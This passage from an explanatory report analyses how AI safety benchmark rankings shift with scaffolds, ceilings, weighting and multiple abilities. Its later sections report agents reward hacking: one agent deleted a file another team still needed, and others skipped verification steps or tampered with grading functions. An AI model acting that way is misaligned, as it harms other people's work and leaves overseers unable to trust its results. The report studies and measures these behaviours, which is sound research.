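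*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports less reassuring results from the same leaderboard. The same model's score varied by as much as 29.8 points between scaffolds, and the best scaffold depended on the model. A scaffold effect that is the same for every model could produce the 29.8-point range, but it can't explain why different models do best in different scaffolds.

The two results are compatible, because Bulut's 5% is a share of the whole spread from the weakest models to the strongest. In the smaller set of runs, the pairing term has a standard deviation of about 0.56, compared with about 2.3 for the language models. A pairing effect of that size can reorder two models of similar ability but is far too small to put a weak model above a strong one. Leading models often have similar safety scores, so such effects could matter more in a safety ranking, although neither study tested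 safety.

The pairing term also absorbs anything else that differs between runs, including the scaffold's version and the number of attempts it allows. Bulut found two runs whose result files contradicted their reported scores; one file marked every task as unresolved. Including those two runs raised the variance of the pairing term from 0.29 to 1.67, so a corrupted file can look like a model that performs badly with a particular scaffold.

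Two models of equal ability can have different chances of passing the same item, which testing experts call differential item functioning. This could happen, for example, if one model has seen some of the benchmark's questions and answers in training.

Land and Bikel tested reward models, which developers train to score other models' responses, on benchmark items whose official answer was probably wrong. One reward model agreed with the official answer on 78% of these items, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel think it may have seen the benchmark data in training, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Either would give it an advantage on those items that its general ability doesn't explain. If the advantage depends on the exact wording, a scaffold that rewrites the questions could remove it and reverse a ranking.

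**The test involves more than one ability.** In this case, a scaffold can reverse the order even if it changes the items identically for every model. Suppose a benchmark draws on two abilities, recognising a true answer in a list and recalling it from memory. The chance of passing an item is then

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*<sub>1</sub> × recognition + *w*<sub>2</sub> × recall)))

where the weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> describe how much the item depends on each ability. Model A is better at recognition (1.5, with 0.2 for recall) and model B is better at recall (1.0, with 0.5 for recognition).

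| Items | Weight on recognition | Weight on recall | A's chance | B's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With answer options | 1.0 | 0.2 | 82% | 67% |
| Options removed | 0.2 | 1.0 | 62% | 75% |

Removing the answer options turned a test of recognition into a test of recall, while both models' abilities stayed the same. The numbers here are invented, but map-reduce might have a similar effect when it doesn't pass the answer options to its workers.

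*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, whose ranking depends on the task. Their totals differed by only seven correct answers on 5,761 reasoning questions, but one did better on an adjective-order task and the other on a logical deduction task. If a single ability explained all the results, two models this close overall should score almost the same on both tasks, so clear leads in opposite directions would suggest that something besides that ability affects the scores.

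Researchers can struggle to distinguish a second ability from items that work differently for different models. If one model does unexpectedly well on 50 items, those items may all require a skill that the researchers haven't identified. The distinction matters less once researchers know what the items have in common.

### Where safety data strain the assumptions

The assumption of a single ability is the most likely to fail. Spagliardi and colleagues note that a model may reliably refuse direct harmful requests but still be vulnerable to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that two or three abilities fit their eight benchmarks, taken together, much better than one.

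A single benchmark is more likely to measure one ability, but the usual checks for this are weak. Spagliardi and colleagues found that their fit reproduced how often models passed each item, with a typical error of at most 4 percentage points. But each item has its own difficulty parameter, so the fit could match those pass rates even if the benchmark mixed several abilities. A high correlation between two rankings doesn't establish that they measure one ability either. In one of Titz's examples, moving a single point breaks the common order but lowers the correlation only from 0.96 to 0.89.

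**Positive discrimination.** Some benchmarks reward opposite behaviour on different items, as Gringras's merged XSTest and OR-Bench set does. A model that refuses more readily tends to do better on the unsafe prompts and worse on the harmless ones. If θ is willingness to refuse, discrimination is negative for the harmless prompts, and a single ability can produce opposite rankings on the two groups of prompts. A scaffold that changes how sharply each group separates the models could then reverse the ranking by total score.

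Wrong answer keys have the same effect, because the strongest models are the most likely to give the true answer and so lose the point. Spagliardi and colleagues' method can't detect either problem directly, since it allows only positive discriminations. Land and Bikel's method is designed to find such items by checking whether the responses fit better when stronger models are assumed to be more likely to match the key or less likely. Among the 200 items it flagged most strongly, 95% had wrong answer keys, according to a panel of strong language models.

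IRT assumes that a model's responses to different items are independent once we know its ability. Near-copies of the same prompt break this assumption. This doesn't change the order of the expected scores, because each is an average of item probabilities whether or not the items are linked, but it does change the amount of noise. If a 500-item benchmark consisted of 100 groups of five items that a model always passed or failed together, it would be only as precise as a 100-item test. Its standard errors would be about 2.2 times as large as the usual formula gives, and some reversals that seemed too large to be noise would fall within it.

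The ordering argument requires only that an item be equally difficult for every model within a configuration, so its difficulty can change between configurations. Measuring ability requires a stronger assumption. An evaluator who estimates item parameters from direct calls and then uses them to calculate abilities under map-reduce assumes that the scaffold did not change those parameters.

Translation can change the difficulty of many items. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared item difficulty in English and other languages, after correcting for overall differences between the languages. On average, 48.3% of the items in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, differed significantly in difficulty from the English version. On MMLU, the figure was 31.8%. A scaffold that rewrites a question or splits it up could plausibly change its difficulty as much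 as translation does. Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that item parameters describe the group of models used to estimate them, so those parameters may not suit a new generation of models, even in direct calls.

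## Why do easy items and ceilings make rankings fragile?

A model with higher ability has a higher expected score, but evaluators see only actual scores, which include noise. When most models pass nearly every item, their expected scores are so close that noise determines much of their ranking. Testing experts call this loss of resolution a ceiling effect.

### How little an easy item reveals

In the two-parameter model, the Fisher information from one response to an item with discrimination *a* is

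*I* = *a*² *P*(1 − *P*)

where *P* is the model's chance of passing. As Hofmann and colleagues note, this reaches its maximum of *a*²/4 when the item's difficulty equals the model's ability, so that *P* is 50%. If the model was almost certain to pass, a pass hardly changes the estimate of its ability.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of passing (*a* = 1) | Information (*a* = 1) | Information (*a* = 2) |
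|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.001 |

With a discrimination of 1, an item four units too easy provides about one fourteenth of the information of a well-matched item. Information adds up across independent items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. A hundred well-matched items therefore give a standard error of 0.2, compared with 0.75 for a hundred items that are four units too easy.

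High discrimination makes this worse. An item with a discrimination of 2 is four times as informative as one with a discrimination of 1 when both items' difficulty matches the model's ability, but less informative when their difficulty is two units below it. The more discriminating item's curve is steep only over a short range of ability, and a strong model is above that range.

Hofmann and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simulated training run on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. As the simulated model improved, the most informative items changed from very easy ones to very difficult ones. Similarly, a safety benchmark that once separated models well can stop doing so because newer models pass most of its items.

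### 97% against 96%

Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy items, all with a discrimination of 1. Model A has a 97% chance of passing each item and model B has a 96% chance. Their abilities differ by

ln(0.97/0.03) − ln(0.96/0.04) = 0.30

The standard error of the gap between their scores is

√(0.97 × 0.03/100 + 0.96 × 0.04/100) = 0.026

or 2.6 points. A's expected lead is only 1 point, so B finishes ahead in about 35% of repeats.

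If every item were about 3.3 units harder, the same two models would have expected scores of 53.7% and 46.3%. The standard error of the gap would rise to 7.1 points, but A's expected lead would rise much more, to 7.4 points, so B would finish ahead in only about 15% of repeats. As scores approach 100%, they vary less from run to run, which can make them look precise, but the gaps between models shrink even faster.

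A "repeat" means giving both models a fresh set of 100 equally difficult items. The calculation assumes that responses are independent and that the gap between the scores follows a bell curve. It also ignores ties, which are common near the ceiling. If we count ties separately, the two models tie on the easy items in about 14% of repeats and B wins outright in about 28%.

An evaluator would need about 1,830 of the easy items to cut the chance of a ranking swap to 5%, but only about 240 of the medium-difficulty ones.

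The effect on rank reversals is larger still, because a reversal involves two noisy rankings. Suppose an evaluator runs A and B in two configurations that make no real difference to either model, with fresh items each time. The order changes if B wins exactly one of the two runs, which has a probability of 2 × 0.35 × 0.65, or about 46%. On the middling items, the probability is about 25%. Reusing the same items would lower both probabilities, because the two runs would share much of the noise.

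When models rank differently in an easy configuration and a harder one, the harder one is usually the better guide to which model has the higher ability, if the items still test the same thing. Often they don't. For example, map-reduce made TruthfulQA harder by hiding the answer options, which also changed what the questions tested.

### Can IRT separate models at the ceiling?

Spagliardi and colleagues argue that item response theory can still distinguish models whose safety scores are nearly the same. Their clearest case is Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 prompts from dialogues in which people tried to get harmful responses from a model. Of the 77 models they analysed, 67 scored above 95%, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models that scored 95.7% and 99.9% were nearly five units apart.

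The plain score already separates the two models clearly in this example. On 1,000 items, those two scores mean 43 failures against one, and the gap of 4.2 points is about 6.5 standard errors. The scores look similar only because both are close to 100, so the example doesn't show that IRT recovers anything the plain score had lost.

The 67 models that score above 95% each have at most 49 failures. That allows only 50 different scores, so some of these models must tie, and many others must be only a few failures apart.

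IRT spreads these models out by stretching the top of the scale. If all 1,000 items were equally difficult, with a discrimination of 1, going from 45 failures to 43 would raise a model's estimated ability by only 0.05, while going from three to one would raise it by 1.1. But the uncertainty also grows. Near the ceiling, *P* is almost 1, so the total information is roughly *a*² times the expected number of failures. The standard error of the ability estimate is about 0.16 for a model expected to fail 43 items and about 1.0 for a model expected to fail one. The gap of 1.1 between one failure and three has a standard error of about 1.2, so it could easily be chance.

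The size of the units also depends on the assumptions behind the fit. When estimating each model's ability, Spagliardi and colleagues assume that abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On that curve, only about 12% of models, or nine of the 77, would have an ability above 1.19, but at least 67 did. So a gap of "nearly five units" between the two models doesn't mean they are nearly five standard deviations apart in the actual spread of abilities.

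IRT can also break ties, because it gives more weight to the more discriminating items. This is sensible when the discrimination estimates are accurate. But if two models each fail one item, their order depends on one response from each, and on item parameters that are hard to estimate because so few models failed those items.

Spagliardi and colleagues did not test whether the finer order is correct. They judged their methods by how well a subset of items reproduced the ranking by plain safety score on the full benchmark. That comparison can't show that an ability ranking is better than the score. A more direct test would be to split the 1,000 items in half, estimate the abilities from each half, and check whether the two halves rank the 67 models similarly.

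### Benchmarks with and without a ceiling

The six benchmarks in the study differ greatly in how many models reach the ceiling and in how evenly their items discriminate. The last column shows the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the items' discriminations divided by their mean. A higher value means that a small number of items account for more of the separation between models.

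| Benchmark | Items | Models | Models above 95% | Variation in discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 77 | 67 | 0.69 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 77 | 19 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 77 | Some | 0.46 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 82 | None | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 29 | None | 0.93 |
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 29 | None | 0.97 |

AIR-Bench contains adversarial prompts in 314 risk categories. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test covering seven areas of safety. WMDP-Bio consists of multiple-choice questions about biology that could be useful for making a weapon, and a correct answer counts as unsafe.

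The lack of a ceiling at 100% on WMDP-Bio is weak evidence of how demanding it is. Each question has four options, so a model that knew no biology and guessed would answer about 75% of them wrongly and score about 75% for safety. Models with little knowledge of biology would therefore bunch at a practical ceiling of about 75% instead of at 100%.

Spagliardi and colleagues also report how well random subsets of items reproduce the full ranking, which gives a rough idea of how much a ceiling matters. On AIR-Bench, 38 random items gave a rank correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, while on Anthropic Red Team, 51 gave only 0.78. HarmBench fits the pattern less well, since 17 random items gave 0.92 even though a quarter of the models scored at least 95%. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that HarmBench is easy to shorten because the models vary little, but little variation should make a ranking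 harder to recover. It seems more likely that the other 58 models differ enough for a few items to rank them.

A hypothetical 100-item test illustrates a coefficient near 1. All the items are well matched to the models' abilities, but ten have a discrimination of 2 and ninety have a discrimination of 0.35, which gives a coefficient of 0.96. The ten high-discrimination items supply 78% of the information but make up only 10% of the plain safety score. If a scaffold garbled just those ten items, the score could fall by at most 10 points, but most of the information that separated the models would be lost.

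Some of the measured variation is probably estimation error, especially on SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio, where the fit used only 29 models. The low values for the benchmarks with a ceiling could also be misleading. When almost every model passes an item, the data contain little information about its discrimination, so the fit relies on the same starting assumption for each such item. That can make the items look more alike than they are.

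### BBQ without answer options

A change of format can push benchmark scores to the ceiling. In Gringras's format experiment, removing the answer options from 60 BBQ questions raised the average score of five models to 99.2%. Each model answered every question twice in each format, and unsafe responses fell from 34 to five out of 600.

Five failures are far too few to rank five models. One model scored 100% and another scored 97.5%, a difference of three failures with 120 responses per model. That gap is larger than the 2-point margin in Gringras's equivalence tests, but if the two models were equally likely to fail, all three failures would come from the same model about a quarter of the time. The evidence is even weaker because each model's 120 responses come from only 60 questions, and a model that fails a question once is more likely to fail it again.

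One of the five models rose from 90% in multiple choice to 99% in the open-ended version. Any model that had led it by several points could then lead it by at most about 1 point, even if its own behaviour had not changed.

### A current ranking of agents that cheat

Ceilings also affect the newest safety rankings. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, which here means cheating to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

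Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* ranks 20 models by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The leading models from three developers are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1% (tied with Claude Opus 5.5) and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. Subtracting these rates from 100% would give safety scores of 99.2%, 95.9% and 92.0%.

According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, which makes at least 125 runs per model. At 125 runs, 0.8% would be a single run. The actual number of runs is probably somewhat higher, because no whole number of runs out of 125 gives 4.1%. Some scenarios presumably have more than one variant.

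Faisal gives the interval for Opus 5.5 as 1.2% to 7.8%. If this is a 95% interval, its width is what we would expect from about 140 independent runs. The table uses 140 runs for every model to estimate which gaps are larger than noise.

| Models compared | Cheating rates | Gap (points) | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.8% and 1.1% | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
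| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.8% and 4.1% | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon | 4.1% and 8.0% | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon | 0.8% and 8.0% | 7.2 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8.0% and 18.6% | 10.6 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

The results support the claim that Astra cheats less often than Neon, but they don't clearly separate Fable from either. The calculation is rough for Astra because a bell curve is a poor approximation with so few failures, but an exact one leads to the same conclusion. With 140 runs each, Astra would have cheated about once and Fable about six times. If the two were equally prone to cheating, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight.

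The larger differences in the ranking are secure. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, far more than any of the leaders. A buyer can safely use the test to rule out the worst models, but it helps much less in choosing among the best.

About twice as many runs would be enough to separate Fable from Neon if their true rates are 4.1% and 8.0%. The extra runs should come from new scenarios. An agent that cheats in a scenario is likely to cheat again when it repeats it, so repeats add less information.

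A large enough test can measure even a low failure rate precisely. In November 2026, Gray Swan also ran a public competition in which people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models. Attackers succeeded least often against GPT-6.1 Terra, in 0.3% of attempts. If the attempts were spread evenly across models, that is about 660 failures in 220,000 attempts, which gives a standard error of about 0.01 percentage points. The true error is larger because one person may try the same trick many times, but the 0.3% rate is still much more precise than a rate of 0.8% from about 140 runs.

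### Harder tasks and floor effects

An evaluator who can't do thousands of runs can use harder tasks instead. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the function that grades the work. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder variants, so two models that both rarely cheat on the standard tasks might differ considerably on the harder ones.

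The same benchmark shows how easily the test environment can push models towards the ceiling. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes that made cheating harder lowered the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The changes did not reduce the models' success at the tasks, so they are clearly worth making in a product, but in a test they leave very few failures with which to rank the models.

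Harder tasks may also measure something slightly different. Thaman suggests that safety training suppresses cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution. If so, a model might cheat less on the harder tasks because it is better at solving them, not because it is more reluctant to cheat.

Floor effects make rankings fragile in the same way as ceiling effects. Because *P*(1 − *P*) is the same at 3% as at 97%, two models with expected scores of 3% and 4% swap places as often as two with 97% and 96%. Floor effects are less common on safety benchmarks because most leading models pass most items. The closest case in Gringras's main study is Llama 4, which resisted the user's opinion on only 11.0% of the sycophancy items in direct calls. A scaffold could have lowered its score by at most 11 points, compared with 49 points for Opus 4.6, which scored 49.0%.

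GPT-5.2 and Opus scored between 32.2% and 49.0% on those items across the two configurations, a range where a response is close to its most informative. So neither a floor nor a ceiling explains why GPT-5.2 overtook Opus under map-reduce.

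## Do safety benchmarks measure one thing?

If a test depends on two abilities, a scaffold can reverse the ranking of two models without changing either model. How often this happens depends partly on how many abilities safety benchmarks measure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied this with factor analysis, a method for checking whether several test scores reflect a smaller number of underlying traits.

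Of their 192 models, 134 had a valid score on every item of all eight benchmarks. For each benchmark, they estimated one ability per model, so each model had eight numbers. They then looked at which of the eight rise and fall together. Their preferred solution has three factors:

| Factor | Benchmark | What the benchmark rewards | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | LLM judge |
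| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model |
| Refusal strictness | AHB | Refusing harmful requests | LLM judge |
| Refusal strictness (reversed) | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | LLM judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | True answers | Text similarity |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String match |
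| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Responding safely to health requests | String match |

### What a factor is

A factor is an unobserved variable that influences several scores. If students who do well in algebra also tend to do well in geometry, a factor called mathematical ability could explain the correlation. A benchmark's loading, usually between −1 and 1, describes how closely its scores follow the factor. If only one factor links two benchmarks, their correlation is the product of their loadings.

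HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, which a single factor could produce if both had loadings of about 0.94. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.77 to −0.67). The same factor can explain this without a second ability if OR-Bench-Hard has a negative loading. Models that refuse readily do well on the first two benchmarks and badly on the third.

A single factor can't explain truthfulness. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer have a correlation of 0.52, which would require loadings of about 0.72 each. HarmBench and TruthfulQA should then have a correlation of about 0.94 × 0.72 = 0.68, positive or negative. But Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimate the correlation between refusal strictness and truthfulness at 0.01, so how strictly a model refuses barely predicts how truthful it is.

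The benchmarks don't divide as neatly as the factors suggest. AHB belongs to the refusal group, but its correlation with TruthfulQA is −0.56. If AHB measured only refusal strictness, the correlation should be close to zero.

### Two factors or three?

Adding a factor always explains more of the variance, so the share explained can't settle how many factors there are. One factor explains 47% of the variance in the eight abilities, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used three further criteria:

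- **RMSEA** measures how far the correlations that the factors predict are from the real ones. Values below 0.06 conventionally count as a close fit. One factor gives 0.32, which is very poor. The value improves with each added factor but never reaches 0.06.
- **CFI** measures how much better the factors fit than a model in which the benchmarks are unrelated. The usual threshold is 0.95. Two factors reach 0.88 and three reach 0.97.
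- **Parallel analysis** keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the corresponding factor in random data. One version of this test keeps three factors and another keeps two.

They also fitted a model with several abilities to the 5,055 items that varied among these models, without first reducing each benchmark to one number. To choose the number of abilities, they checked how well the fitted model predicted the results of models left out of the fit. Adding a second ability improved the log-likelihood of these predictions by 14,718 units, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by only 2,286. The Bayesian information criterion was best with two abilities.

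Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that there are at least two abilities and use the third factor to describe additional structure. This seems right, and there is another reason to doubt the third factor. It rests on only two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which are the only two scored by string matching. Their correlation of 0.58 could partly reflect how models phrase refusals. The contextual-harm factor also correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness, so the two are far from independent.

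The number of factors may also depend on which models are tested. These range from 1 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. Two benchmarks could rank models similarly across that range but still rank the best five differently.

### How two abilities can reverse a ranking

Suppose model A has abilities of 2 and 0, and model B has abilities of 0.5 and 1.5. A test gives weight *w* to the first ability and 1 − *w* to the second. The weighted abilities are

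A: 2*w* + 0(1 − *w*) = 2*w*

B: 0.5*w* + 1.5(1 − *w*) = 1.5 − *w*

A leads when 2*w* is greater than 1.5 − *w*, which means when *w* is greater than 0.5.

| Weight on the first ability | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.7 | A |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | A |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Tie |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | B |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.3 | B |

Neither model changes anywhere in the table. With only one ability, changing the weight could not reverse the order.

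Evaluators can weight the same benchmarks differently, which can change which model ranks first. In Gringras's direct calls, GPT-5.2 led Llama 4 by 31.5 points on the sycophancy items. On the merged XSTest and OR-Bench set, the published totals imply scores of about 55% for GPT-5.2 and 82% for Llama 4, mainly because GPT-5.2 refused many harmless prompts. In a weighted average of these two tests, GPT-5.2 leads if sycophancy has more than about 46% of the weight, and Llama 4 leads if it has less.

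Gringras's overall score counts every item equally, so BBQ and TruthfulQA, which have the most items, together receive 62% of the weight. Giving the four benchmarks equal weight would put Mistral about 1 point ahead of GPT-5.2 in direct calls, instead of half a point behind. Both gaps are within noise, but nobody has a strong reason to prefer either weighting.

A scaffold can have the same effect by widening the gap on one benchmark and narrowing it on another. In Gringras's chains of review calls, replacing the neutral instructions with the aggressive ones widened Llama 4's lead over GPT-5.2 on BBQ from 3.7 points to 8.0 and narrowed GPT-5.2's lead on TruthfulQA from 7.0 to 6.0. GPT-5.2 therefore went from 1.7 points ahead to 1.0 behind in a plain average of the two benchmarks, although the order did not change on either one. These overall gaps are also small enough to be chance. Unlike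 in the invented example, the models' answers did change.

### Generalizability theory

Factor analysis needs many models. With only a few, researchers can use generalizability theory to estimate how much of the difference between the models' average scores would remain if the benchmark or scaffold changed. Educational testing experts developed the theory to study raters and exam tasks.

Two invented cases illustrate the idea. In both, the second benchmark is 40 points harder than the first on average.

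| Case | Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | A | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Stable | B | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Unstable | A | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Unstable | B | 80% | 50% | 65% |

In the stable case, A leads by 10 points on both benchmarks. In the unstable case, each model leads on one benchmark and their averages are equal. Whether the ranking is stable depends on the interaction, meaning how much a model's lead depends on the benchmark. The difficulty of the benchmarks doesn't change the ranking, because it affects both models equally.

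The theory splits the variance in scores into a part for each source. For models tested on *n<sub>b</sub>* benchmarks in *n<sub>s</sub>* scaffolds, the generalizability coefficient is

G = σ²<sub>model</sub> / (σ²<sub>model</sub> + σ²<sub>model×benchmark</sub>/*n<sub>b</sub>* + σ²<sub>model×scaffold</sub>/*n<sub>s</sub>* + σ²<sub>rest</sub>/(*n<sub>b</sub>n<sub>s</sub>*))

The first term is the variance of the stable differences between models. The other terms are error because they can change the models' order. Each error term shrinks as the evaluator averages over more benchmarks or scaffolds. G is 1 if all the variance in the averages reflects stable differences and 0 if none of it does.

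Whether an interaction counts as error depends on the claim. *AI Cartography* (2026) ranks models by their average over six benchmarks and counts every interaction with the benchmark as error. That is appropriate if the benchmarks stand in for others the evaluator might have chosen, in which case the theory calls them a random facet. If the evaluator cares only about these six benchmarks, they are a fixed facet, and a model's special strength on one of them is part of what the evaluator wants to measure.

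*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for leaderboards that test agents' capabilities rather than their safety, reliability can depend greatly on whether complete systems or the underlying models are being ranked. Rankings of complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, had a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994, depending on the benchmark. Rankings of the underlying models, which count a good match between model and scaffold as error, had a reliability between 0.148 and 0.841.

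Repeating a test in the same configuration can't detect these interactions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) simulated language models grading students' writing. Repeated runs of a single configuration agreed closely, with a typical reliability of 0.93. Counting variation across prompts and grading models as error lowered the reliability of a single grade to 0.74.

### Gringras's estimate

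Gringras applied the theory to five models, four scaffold configurations (including direct calls) and four benchmarks. Each of the 80 combinations contributed one safety score. Gringras treated scaffolds and benchmarks as random facets because he wanted to know whether a model would keep its rank if either changed.

The result was G = 0.251. Gringras estimates the variance of the stable differences between models at about 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 points. A G of 0.251 then implies an error of about 4.5 points in each model's average, which is larger than the typical stable difference. Most of this error comes from models doing unexpectedly well or badly on particular benchmarks.

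The 95% interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so the average could be anywhere from useless to very reliable. Gringras calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing five models at random from the original five, with repeats allowed. It is wide mostly because of Opus 4.6, which scored 80.5% averaged over the four configurations, while the other four models scored between 66.8% and 70.5%. About a third of random draws leave Opus out, and the remaining models' scores are so close that G would then probably be near zero.

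Gringras also calculated how much of the variance in single responses, each scored 0 or 1, comes from each source:

| Source | Share of variance | Can it change the order of the models' averages? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% | No |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9% | Yes, if the choice of benchmarks changes |
| Model | 1.5% | This is the average difference between models |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5% | No |
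| Model × scaffold | 0.5% | Yes |
| Scaffold | 0.5% | No |
| Everything else | 77.6% | Partly |

For rankings, the important comparison is between the variance explained by the model (1.5%) and by its interaction with the benchmark (1.9%). Gringras emphasises that the benchmark explains about 33 times as much variance as the scaffold, but this ratio has little to do with rankings. It mainly reflects that models pass about 91% of BBQ items but only 34% of sycophancy items, which lowers every model's average. Scaffolds can also have large individual effects despite explaining little variance overall. DeepSeek's TruthfulQA scores, for example, span 47.5 points across the four configurations.

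### Why the estimate changed

In the March 2026 version of the study, Gringras reported G = 0.000, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.752. The estimated variance of the stable differences was slightly negative, which can happen because the method subtracts the spread that interactions would produce from the spread of the models' averages. A variance can't be negative, so Gringras set it to zero. On an early project page, Gringras summed up the finding as "Rankings reverse completely across benchmarks."

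The claim that rankings reverse completely was too strong even for a G of zero, which means only that the data show no stable differences. A complete reversal would mean that a high place on one benchmark predicts a low place on another. The corrected data clearly contradict this claim. In direct calls, Opus leads the other four models on the sycophancy items, on the merged refusal set, and on BBQ and TruthfulQA combined.

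The March analysis described scaffolds and benchmarks as fixed facets, and the October revision describes them as random. This can't explain the new value of G, because when Gringras ran the October analysis on the data from before the exclusions, G was still 0.00, with the same upper limit of 0.75. The change must therefore come from excluding 2,696 records.

Of these, 2,000 were the mislabelled Gemini sycophancy responses, which came from an older model. They had a large effect on the March result because they made the model labelled Gemini look extremely inconsistent. It ranked second on BBQ and last on sycophancy, where it apparently resisted the user's opinion only 6% of the time in direct calls, but part of that contrast came from comparing two different models.

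Gringras also had to drop Gemini 3 Pro from the main analysis because it had no sycophancy score. But this doesn't seem to explain the rise in G. A different fitting method that keeps Gemini's scores on the other three benchmarks gives 0.37, and leaving out the sycophancy benchmark gives 0.58. The mislabelled records are therefore probably the main cause. Gringras doesn't report an analysis that removes only those 2,000 records, so the other 696 exclusions, mostly empty responses, may also have contributed.

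The uncertainty matters more than the new value, because all of these alternative estimates have intervals that include zero. In the March version, Gringras called composite safety scores "statistically incoherent". Given this uncertainty, Gringras concludes in the October revision that the data can't establish whether the scores are reliable.

### Should anyone combine the scores?

A composite score averages several benchmarks into one number. The main statistical argument for it is that averaging reduces the influence of any single benchmark. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine agent benchmarks, instead of using one, raises the reliability of a general ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Their calculation assumes that the benchmarks all measure a shared ability about equally well. Safety benchmarks have much less in common, and some reward opposite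 behaviour. Gringras projects that even twelve safety benchmarks and eight scaffolds would give a G of only 0.51.

A practical argument for composite scores is that a company buying one model has to weigh bias against sycophancy somehow, and a published formula makes that weighting visible. A composite can be useful for this without measuring a single ability, just as a consumer price index combines rent and food without assuming that a single underlying cause drives both.

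For such a buyer, the benchmarks are a fixed facet. With the mix of benchmarks fixed and only the scaffolds varying, the same theory gives a G of about 0.89 for Gringras's overall scores for the five models. Without Opus, G falls to zero, because the other four models change places so much between scaffolds. The composite can therefore identify Opus as the leader on these four benchmarks but can't rank the other models. Gringras built the pipeline mainly with Opus, so even Opus's lead needs independent confirmation.

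Fonseca Rivera and colleagues object that a plain average gives extra weight to whatever several similar benchmarks measure. Five of their eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, and only OR-Bench-Hard directly penalises refusing harmless ones. If the scorers made no errors, a model that refused everything would get full marks on those five and average at least 62.5%, while a model that refused nothing would average at most 37.5%. A developer could therefore raise a model's composite score by making the model refuse more requests of every kind.

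They also tested when the benchmarks in a composite agree enough for a few items to recover its ranking of models. In a plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the scores partly cancel out, because models that score higher on one tend to score lower on another. A ranking estimated from 25 well-chosen items had a correlation of 0.79 with the full ranking. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that refusing harmless requests counts in a model's favour, raised this to 0.96.

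The reversed composite measures refusal strictness well but safety badly, since a model that refused everything would come first. Consistency alone therefore can't justify a composite. Kishore makes the same point with the simulated grades, which rose more with answer length than human grades did. The reliability figures were high anyway, but some of the variation treated as real differences between answers was variation in length.

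Gringras proposes publishing a table of safety scores for each benchmark and configuration, with no composite score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues would allow a composite if the evaluator justifies the weights and also reports the separate abilities. Their position seems better for buyers, who will combine the numbers anyway. But a composite supports only a claim about the mixture of behaviours defined by its weights. Calling the top-ranked model "the safest model" implies that the ranking would hold under other reasonable weights, which Gringras's data can't establish.

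## What does a rank reversal reveal about a model's robustness?

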